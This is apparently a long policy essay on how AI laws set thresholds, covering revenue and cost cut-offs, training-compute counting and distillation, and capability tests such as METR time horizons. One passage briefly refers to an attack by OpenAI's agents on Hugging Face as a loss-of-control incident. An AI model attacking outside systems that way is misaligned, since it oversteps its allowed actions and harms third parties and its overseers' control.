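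A narrow count of costs is also easy to game. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the teacher model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. If a law counted only the final run, a project that cost $100 million could therefore be recorded as costing $10 million.

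But a broad count of spending covers more start-ups. Appenzeller and Perault say that many models would exceed $100 million if research were counted, because investors give young companies large sums to spend on training. Their objection is about whether heavy spending makes a company large, so better accounting wouldn't resolve it.

Some legislators have set much lower figures for individual models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Applying the $5 million figure would still require dividing the cost of one model among its builders, which the annual figure avoids.

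### The case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue because it shows that a company has succeeded in the market. A company with large sales can pay for lawyers, accountants and audits. Revenue also avoids the problem of attributing a model that several developers worked on, since each sale belongs to the company that made it. They concede that a low cut-off could still hurt young companies, which may have substantial sales and even larger computing bills.

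The three cut-offs given as examples range from $5 million to $550 billion, but the bills they come from support the argument less neatly than the figures alone do.

The $550 billion figure comes from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at dominant online platforms. A company could meet that threshold through either its stock-market value or its sales. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were each worth far more than $550 billion, but none had annual sales that high, so a test based on revenue alone would have exempted all three.

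The $100 billion cut-off comes from Texas Senate Bill 668, which applies to companies that use AI to serve people in Texas, whether or not they develop it. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives the bill's aim as transparency and accountability in the use of AI by large corporations. The cut-off suits that aim because it would cover a giant retailer with a chatbot. It would suit a law about AI developers much less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had sales far below $100 billion at the time.

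The Texas bill also treats a company as large if an owner with a stake of more than 25% has $100 billion in revenue. It would therefore cover a start-up in which a technology company of that size held a 30% stake, even without the control that SB 53 requires.

Appenzeller and Perault cite Colorado's $5 million cut-off as an example of one so low that it would capture many start-ups. That cut-off is low, and the bill was stricter than they suggest. To be exempt from certain disclosure duties, a developer had to have less than $5 million in annual revenue, less than $10 million from outside investors and less than five years of operation with revenue. Its systems also had to stay below set limits on the number of important decisions they made about people.

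The condition about investors addresses a weakness that the other two bills do not. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. Any revenue test would classify it as small, which is the error the California report warned about. SB 53's compute threshold guards only against the opposite error of treating a bank or carmaker that is just trying out AI as a large developer.

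If the purpose of a threshold is to spare firms that can't bear the cost of compliance, it should count money raised alongside money earned. A compliance bill of $1 million is a serious problem for a company with $5 million, but it is 0.1% of $1 billion in funding. Appenzeller and Perault might reply that a young laboratory needs all its investors' money for computing, but a fixed cost takes only a small share of a sum that large. Colorado's $10 million threshold is probably too low for companies that train large models, though the same approach would work with a higher figure.

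### Do companies stay small to avoid a rule?

A company just below a size limit has a reason to stop growing. The effect is visible in France, where many labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm that reaches that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and report its labor contracts to the authorities every month. Laying off ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

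*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) measures the effect with tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year. Its main estimates use manufacturers, of which there were roughly 200,000. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. Firms pile up at 49, there is a gap just above, and then the line resumes at a lower level with the same slope.

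To estimate the cost of the rules from this pattern, the economists modeled a manager of ability *α* who hires *n* workers at wage *w* and produces *αf(n)*. Up to 49 workers, the firm's profit is *αf(n)* − *wn*. Above that, it is *αf(n)* − *τwn* − *F*, where *τ* raises the cost of every worker and *F* is a one-off cost of crossing the threshold. A fixed cost alone would produce a pile-up and a gap, but only a cost per worker would also lower the rest of the line, so the economists could infer *τ* from the size of the drop.

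They estimated *τ* at 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. With their other main estimates, this implies about 9% fewer firms at each size above the gap than the line below 50 would predict. The estimate of *F* was slightly negative, perhaps because the required record-keeping also helps managers run the firm. Together, these estimates mean that hiring the 50th worker costs about a fifth of one average wage in extra regulation, and each worker after that adds 2.3% of a wage. The tax estimate depends on how quickly a firm's returns are assumed to diminish as it grows, and other assumptions put it between 0.7% and 5.9%.

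Firms also tended to stay just below the 50-employee threshold. About 12% of those with exactly 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47. Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained because wages were lower, while workers lost the most. These estimates don't include possible benefits such as fewer accidents.

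This is good evidence that size limits can change behavior, but the estimates don't apply to AI developers. The French rules imposed a cost that was almost entirely per worker, whereas much of the cost of AI rules is fixed. In the French model, a fixed cost makes some firms wait before crossing the threshold but doesn't keep raising the cost of growth afterward. The estimated tax was also only 0.8% in business services, which are probably closer to software than manufacturing is. And France has enough firms for a statistical pattern to emerge, while very few companies train models with 10^26 operations.

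The level of the cut-off matters as well. Suppose that crossing SB 53's $500 million cut-off cost a developer $5 million a year, and that it kept 20 cents of each extra dollar in sales. Staying below the cut-off would pay only if the developer expected to add less than $25 million in sales, or 5% growth. A fast-growing AI company would pass through that range in weeks. With a $5 million cut-off, compliance costs of $300,000 and the same margin, staying below would pay if the developer expected to add less than $1.5 million, or 30% growth. The French study is therefore a better warning about low cut-offs like Colorado's than about California's.

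A company also has more control over some metrics than others. Few businesses would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, but a developer planning a $105 million training run could easily trim it to $99 million.

### Relief for small firms in the EU

European lawmakers have tried to soften this kind of sudden jump in obligations. The AI Act already made concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and generally no more than €50 million in turnover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps" from July 2026. ACT, which had lobbied for the change, defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. According to the regulation's preamble, companies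 that outgrow the smaller category still struggle with paperwork but suddenly face the rules for large enterprises.

Both groups can now describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, which certification bodies must accept. They can also scale their quality-management procedures to their size, and they get priority access to the EU-level regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under official supervision.

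Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For most violations, the AI Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now the lower of the two, so for a company with €150 million in turnover it falls from €15 million to €4.5 million. The change does not apply to fines for practices the Act prohibits outright.

Another concession applies only to the smaller category, small and medium-sized enterprises. They may follow a simplified version of parts of the quality-management system if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Under EU law, a holding of 25% or more usually makes two companies partners, so a start-up partly owned by a large corporation may not qualify, as under the Texas bill.

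Even with this relief, a small provider of a high-risk system must keep the "degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. The most valuable relief may be the extra time, which companies of every size received. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment now begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. ACT points out that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper.

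*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendments kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models. ACT considers this a disappointment for its members. Keeping the duties is easier to defend as a way of matching regulation to a product's reach, since a small company's general-purpose model can end up inside thousands of other products, while a recruitment tool from a company of the same size affects the people who apply through its customers.

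### Exemption or lighter duties

A legislature can spare small firms by leaving them out of the law, as the Texas bill does; by giving them fewer duties, as SB 53 does with its revenue test; or by making the same duties cheaper to carry out, as the EU does with its simplified form. Appenzeller and Perault mostly argue for leaving small firms out, but their reasons, based on the cost of lawyers and accountants, support all three approaches.

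Exempting small firms does little harm when the danger shrinks with the size of the firm. Colorado's threshold, based on the number of decisions a system makes, suits this kind of danger because a tool that screens fifty job applicants can't discriminate against thousands. The same reasoning fails for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a single misused copy may be enough to cause the harm. Exempting that model's developer would save a fixed sum but remove the rule's protection entirely.

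Lighter or cheaper duties also create a smaller jump in obligations at the threshold than a full exemption does. A company that goes from filing a two-page notice to filing twenty pages has less reason to stay small than one that has never had to file anything. The authorities would also know that the company exists and what it is building.

Simplified forms reduce the cost of describing a safety test, but the company still has to run it. ACT says its members need practical tools and templates but have so far received mostly changes to the legal text. Where the testing itself is the main expense, a government that wants small firms to do it may have to pay for some of it or provide the testers.

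SB 53 leaves room for a compromise. California could require a short safety framework from every frontier developer, but require the annual reviews and quarterly summaries only from companies with high revenue or ample funding.

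## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

A law that exempts small firms still needs a way to identify models that may be dangerous, and most AI laws use the number of operations used in training. Lawmakers treat this number as a proxy for what a model can do because, for most of the past decade, models trained with more operations could do more. The proxy worked fairly well when the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, but it works less well now. In December 2026, a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

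### From operations to capability

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as training compute grew. It was roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the compute, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%. Researchers call this kind of pattern a scaling law. Models with lower loss also tended to write better code and answer harder questions.

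*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the chain of correlations that a compute threshold relies on: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose. On some tasks models got worse as they grew, and on others they seemed to improve in sudden jumps. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well a society can withstand an attack. The looseness compounds, so if each correlation were 0.9, with unrelated errors, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.73.

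What compute has in its favor is that a developer can work it out before training starts. The usual approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backward through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

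Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while SB 53 doesn't classify it as a frontier model. Meta chose both inputs, so it could have known this before training began.

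For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, or "experts", the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters used gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complained that no policy specified how to treat such models and recommended counting every expert. A law that counts the operations a developer performs arguably already requires the smaller figure, because parameters that aren't used for a token add no operations.

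### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended using compute thresholds to trigger light duties. They argued that more burdensome duties need a more precise metric. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then decide which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions, such as protecting the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, have to start during training. Compute could trigger those too, provided the developer may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler argued that rules on discrimination or copyright shouldn't depend on compute at all.

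They also thought compute was hard to game. A developer who has settled on a method can't use much less compute without getting a weaker model, but might well be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without making it less useful.

When regulators use compute only as a first filter, the errors that matter most are the dangerous models it misses. A harmless model that it catches is cleared after the developer pays for some tests and a report, but nobody tests a dangerous model that it misses, so nothing later in the process corrects the mistake. The cut-off should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers should be light enough to make that tolerable.

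Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which sells language models. She called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that no policy had justified its threshold. She also listed small models that beat much larger ones. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only parameters, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the 6*ND* formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. That gap still matters, because the EU's and California's thresholds differ by only a factor of ten.

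She also objects that two models with identical compute can differ greatly in danger if only one developer trained its model to refuse harmful requests. This is a good reason not to set safeguards by compute, but it only weakly counts against using compute to decide which models to test, since someone has to check whether the refusals work. Heim and Koessler similarly thought her essay lacked nuance about the function of thresholds.

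Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, made the simplest case for compute thresholds, which is that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. This is compatible with Hooker's examples, because small models kept overtaking the large models of a year or two earlier while the largest new models stayed ahead. A compute threshold could therefore still work in a law aimed at the most advanced models, but not in one aimed at a fixed level of danger, because models would keep reaching that level with less compute.

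Both papers predate OpenAI's o1, which in September 2024 made long reasoning before an answer a standard technique, and each is now partly out of date. Hooker wrote that no deployed model met the American threshold, which stopped being true with Grok 3, but was right that many of the gains would come from outside the big training run. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if it weakened at all. They advised regulators to count only pre-training toward the threshold and leave later improvements to capability tests. That advice looks much worse now, because a model that stays below the threshold may never reach the tests.

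### Better algorithms

Developers have learned to get more from each unit of training compute by removing duplicates from their data, choosing better examples and redesigning the network. Hooker found that the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Tuning models to the leaderboard's questions may explain some of the increase, but not all of it, since small models also became much more useful in practice.

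Better training methods can bring a model under a fixed cut-off even if its developer isn't trying to evade the rules. Suppose these methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, close to the EU's threshold and far below California's.

### Distillation

A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a teacher model above the EU's threshold and a student model that is nearly as capable but stays below it.

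The EU's rule that computing spent on synthetic data counts toward the total does very little to account for distillation. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^20 operations to produce a billion tokens of worked solutions. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Training the teacher took almost 50,000 times as many operations as producing those tokens would, so the total reflects distillation only if it includes the teacher's training.

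Fenwick notes that the AI Act can still cover such a student model, because it also allows high-impact capabilities to be established with indicators and benchmarks. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest share they knew of for a large model was 14%. They saw little point in counting fine-tuning compute.

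The share of compute used after pre-training is a poor guide to how much it affects performance. By some estimates, improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that straddles California's threshold of 10^26.

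Reinforcement learning has since become the stage in which models learn many of the skills a regulator would worry about. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had suggested that laboratories use pre-training loss to help set limits on their own progress. Pre-training loss is a more direct measure of capability than compute, and it automatically reflects improvements in algorithms. But reinforcement learning doesn't affect it, so it misses any skills that models gain in that stage.

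Including reinforcement learning in the operation count, as SB 53 and the EU do, only partly helps. The scaling laws that justified compute as a proxy were measured on pre-training alone. An operation used in reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used in pre-training, but both count equally toward the total.

### Computing spent on answers

A finished model gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it writes many answers and keeps the best. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) illustrates how large this effect might be. A capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that does more work per question. These figures are not measurements, but even a tenfold reduction would lower the training compute needed from California's threshold to the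 EU's.

Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's emerging code of practice all leave inference out of their thresholds. A training threshold can't easily account for inference, because the developer doesn't control how much compute others use to run the model. Anyone who downloads or steals a model can use as much compute as they can get to answer a single question. They can also connect the model to a search engine or paste in biology papers. Hooker pointed out that this could raise the risk of misuse while adding almost nothing to the training total.

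Several modest models working together as agents, with tools and memory, can do things that none of them could do alone. It isn't clear whether a regulator should count only the largest model's training compute or the total for all of them.

### Text, images and biology

A threshold designed for language models is far too high for most other kinds of model. According to its model card, the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours to train in 2022. Even if every chip had run at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second, training would have taken about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/600 of California's threshold. Yet people can use such models to make convincing fake photographs.

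Biological models matter more for a law about catastrophes. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Hooker objected that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM already exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without any clear sign that it was more dangerous than earlier models. Hooker also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, because only the general threshold of 10^26 would then apply.

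The state laws omit even this flawed provision. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialized protein models of any size.

A single compute threshold makes the opposite error with multilingual models, overstating their danger. Each added language takes up some of a model's capacity, so a multilingual model needs more compute to match the performance of a single-language model. Hooker had a stake in this point because her lab specialized in multilingual models, but the point is correct.

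### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish went on to co-found Anthropic, where he works on scaling models safely. On December 4, 2026, he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The operation counts include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by McCandlish.

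"Most" is weak evidence here, because it would be true even if Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models were below the threshold and nearly all its best ones were above it. The fact that some models below the threshold had advanced the frontier is more informative. McCandlish gave no total for any individual model and didn't explain the counting method, so it isn't clear whether the figures include abandoned runs or the training of teacher models.

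SB 53 still covers Anthropic despite the disclosure. "Most" implies that at least one model is above 10^26, which is enough to make the company a frontier developer, and it must publish and follow a safety framework. But the law requires reports on new models only for frontier models. Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model were among the most capable in the world.

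McCandlish drew a similar lesson from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules. The incident might not have been reportable under SB 53 because the law defines incidents narrowly. The model's training compute could be another reason, because the law's provision on loss of control applies only to frontier models. If the agents ran on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, that provision would not have applied, even though OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and a lower compute threshold would have been part of the remedy.

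When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure that AB 1 would adopt. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. That expected disadvantage makes the recommendation more credible, although his claim about efficiency also promotes Anthropic's engineering.

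### What to count

Laws and researchers differ on which operations to include in the total. The table shows the narrow count that Heim and Koessler recommend and the full count that Casper and colleagues propose.

| Computing used for | Narrow count | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Left out | Included | Included | Included |
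| Making synthetic data | Left out | Not named | Included | Included |
| Abandoned runs | Left out | Not named | Not named | Included |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not named | Not named | Included, unless another developer gave it away |
| Work done only for safety | Left out | Included if it is fine-tuning | Left out if it adds no capability | Left out |

Heim and Koessler thought the details of how to count compute were not critical, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and a model near a threshold would soon have successors far above it. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is less so if leading models now stay near the threshold for years. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 on runs it abandons. Counting only pre-training gives 7 × 10^25, and the count in SB 53 probably gives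 9 × 10^25 because it adds reinforcement learning. Both are below California's threshold of 10^26. Including the abandoned runs brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

The narrow count follows guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Casper and colleagues object that this guidance lets developers leave out discarded branches and repeated computations, which gives them a reason to move as much of a project as possible into the exempt categories. The first two of their own seven principles are to count everything a developer spends on a project and to leave out resources that others give away.

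The third exempts work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering abusive images out of the training data or testing for threats to national security. Without this exemption, a developer close to the threshold would save on compliance by doing less safety work. The exemption is easy to abuse because much training makes a model both safer and more useful. The developer would therefore have to justify each exclusion in a form that auditors can check.

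The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates, for example when a developer has bought answers from a competitor's model and can't know how much compute that model used to produce them. The fifth requires an itemized report of every estimate and exemption, much as companies must explain the values they assign to assets.

The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. A developer can shift a project from compute to cost by paying people to write data, which takes almost no computing, or from cost to compute by generating the data with machines, which is cheaper but takes a lot. SB 1047 required a model to meet both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the duties by staying below either one. The seventh principle is to update the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

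None of the seven settles what counts as one operation. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and 8-bit calculations usually run about twice as fast. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If a law counts both kinds of operation equally, a developer that switches to 8-bit training on those chips could reach the threshold in less than a quarter of the chip time.

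### Who can check the count

A data center operator can estimate a training run's compute without seeing the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran. Heim and Koessler valued this method because it protects trade secrets, but it is less precise than the 6*ND* formula. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that comes to 1.1 × 10^26, just above California's threshold, whereas the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25. The difference is mostly time the chips spent waiting for data or for each other. An operator that didn't know how busy the chips were could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

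The method also depends on the operator being independent of the developer. When a company trains in its own data centers, as Meta and Google do, nobody outside the company has the records unless the law requires it to share them.

Outsiders with no records estimate training compute less accurately. Nesov had earlier used prices and hardware to estimate that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started from a training run of about 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's statement, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. He still thinks that the company's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceed the threshold, but these are also guesses. If careful observers can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't rely on public information to find a developer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't cover it.

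Training spread over many sites would make the records less useful. Chips in a large training run normally exchange results constantly, which keeps them in one building or a few linked ones. Decentralized methods let groups of chips exchange results less often, so the groups can be far apart. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* presents this as a new difficulty for thresholds, in addition to the one posed by o1. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 operations equally among twenty providers, each would handle 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold, and none would have a reason to report it. A regulator could add the shares together only if every provider, including those in other countries, had to identify its large customers and report their totals.

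Checking the computing used to produce answers would be even harder. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that major companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. But none is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and those that depend on a commercial provider become much less effective once people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

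### What a compute filter can still do

Training compute can still identify a very large training run before it begins, which the other metrics can't do. A run far bigger than any before it is likely to produce a model with unfamiliar abilities, regardless of how models trained with less compute have changed.

Compute also identifies companies better than it identifies models. Hyperdimensional considers Biden's threshold a plausible first draft because it was basically meant to get four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, to talk to the government about their plans. A developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations almost certainly has the staff and methods to build a strong model with less compute. A law could therefore apply duties to all of a developer's advanced models once one of them crosses the threshold. SB 53's whistleblower protections already work this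 way, but its reports on new models don't. If they did, the Claude models below the threshold would have needed reports too.

The other obvious fix is to lower the cut-off to 10^25. This would cover models like Llama 3.1 405B and probably many of the Claude models that McCandlish described, but also more harmless ones. That is acceptable if the immediate duties are to give notice and run a set of tests, but much less so if the rules include resident inspectors or the fines that SB 1047 proposed. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, recommends cut-offs that move over time and clearer rules on counting operations. Clearer counting rules would be the easier change to make, and a lower threshold would make them more urgent because more developers would have to calculate their training compute.

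Neither fix would cover a developer that has never trained a large model and starts from someone else's open model. It might use 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, to teach that model to find weaknesses in software. Lowering the threshold enough to include this developer would also cover thousands of students and small companies doing the same thing for ordinary reasons.

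## Could a test of dangerous capabilities be the trigger instead?

A capability test could catch a developer that uses little computing to teach someone else's model to break into computers, because the score depends on what the finished model can do, not on how much computing went into it. If lawmakers want to prevent misuse, this is very nearly what they want to measure, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend capability tests for that purpose. But a legal trigger also needs a number that holds up when a company disputes it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update from the nonprofit testing group METR, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

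### Building a trigger

If a law is meant to stop people from using AI to break into computer networks, its drafters must first name the harm. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since almost any chatbot can help write a scam email. They might settle on attacks that let someone with ordinary programming skills get into a well-defended company network.

A test of dangerous capabilities has to resemble the harm and be safe to run. To test hacking, evaluators could build copies of company networks, leave realistic weaknesses in them and tell the model to reach a particular file. Biology is much harder to test, because evaluators can't check instructions for a weapon by making one. They have to rely on stand-ins, such as exam questions or laboratory trials in which novices handle harmless organisms with and without a model's help.

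The drafters also have to set a passing score. Requiring success on half the tasks may be too high a bar, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A score of 5% is therefore alarming where attackers lose little by failing and nobody notices, but much less so where one failure alerts the defenders.

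A trigger should test the model with its protections against misuse turned off, since the aim is to find the models that need them. A second test with the protections on can then show whether the developer has done enough. The system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 of June 2026, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, describes several layers of protection against biological and cyber misuse, including training against misuse, real-time checks on answers, signals from the user's account and different access for different users.

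The rule also has to specify who runs the test and what a developer must do if the model has dangerous capabilities. The tester could be the developer, an outside group or a government agency. The duty has to be something a developer can still do after training, such as vetting users before giving them full access or guarding the model's weights against theft. Neither precaution helps much once the developer has put the weights on the internet, so open models have to be tested before release.

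### Developers' own thresholds

Large AI companies already have voluntary safety frameworks that set levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the levels. A stricter law could use one of these levels as its trigger.

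The best capability triggers would describe a harm outside the company and use a test that outsiders can repeat. OpenAI's biology level describes such a harm but sets no number for what counts as "meaningful" help.

When the evidence is private, it can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. One example is an Anthropic threshold that concerns the speed of AI research rather than misuse. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will have crossed it when AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the fall of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded from the published findings that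 the company had already crossed it. A court would have trouble settling that from public evidence, and it would have the same trouble with a misuse threshold that rested on a company's internal judgment.

A law could more safely borrow the description of the harm and have someone other than the developer set the test and the score. Bommasani and colleagues hope the frameworks will lead companies to agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, with outside auditors keeping standards consistent across companies. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought it premature to write any particular set of tests into law. They suggested that developers first report the tests they already run, and that regulators later make some of those tests mandatory. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers could give regulators this information.

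A law could also state the amount of harm that triggers it. In October 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures make the law's purpose clear, but no test gives its result in deaths or dollars, so someone would still have to decide, for example, how many simulated break-ins correspond to $1 billion in damage.

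### What a score depends on

METR's "time horizon" is probably the best-documented measure of what AI agents can do. It covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It isn't a test of misuse, but a legal trigger would face most of the same problems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group mostly pays professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

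*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the level of reliability required. If *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is only 3 hours. A law with a ten-hour cut-off would cover this model only if it used the 50% horizon rather than the 80% horizon.

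Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be between about 4 and 23 hours. If horizons double every four months, that factor equals almost five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which helps forecasters, but a regulator with a fixed cut-off needs the absolute horizon, which is less reliable.

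Equal steps on the scale don't mean equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal cut-off between 2 and 30 minutes would separate models that barely differ in ability.

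Before each test, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts it on practice tasks. METR also limits the time and text a model may use. A better scaffold or a larger budget can raise the score without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 has a setting that lets it create sub-agents. Attackers will use the best tools they can find, so a test with weak tools would understate the danger. A model below the cut-off in March might also be above it in September because somebody published a better scaffold.

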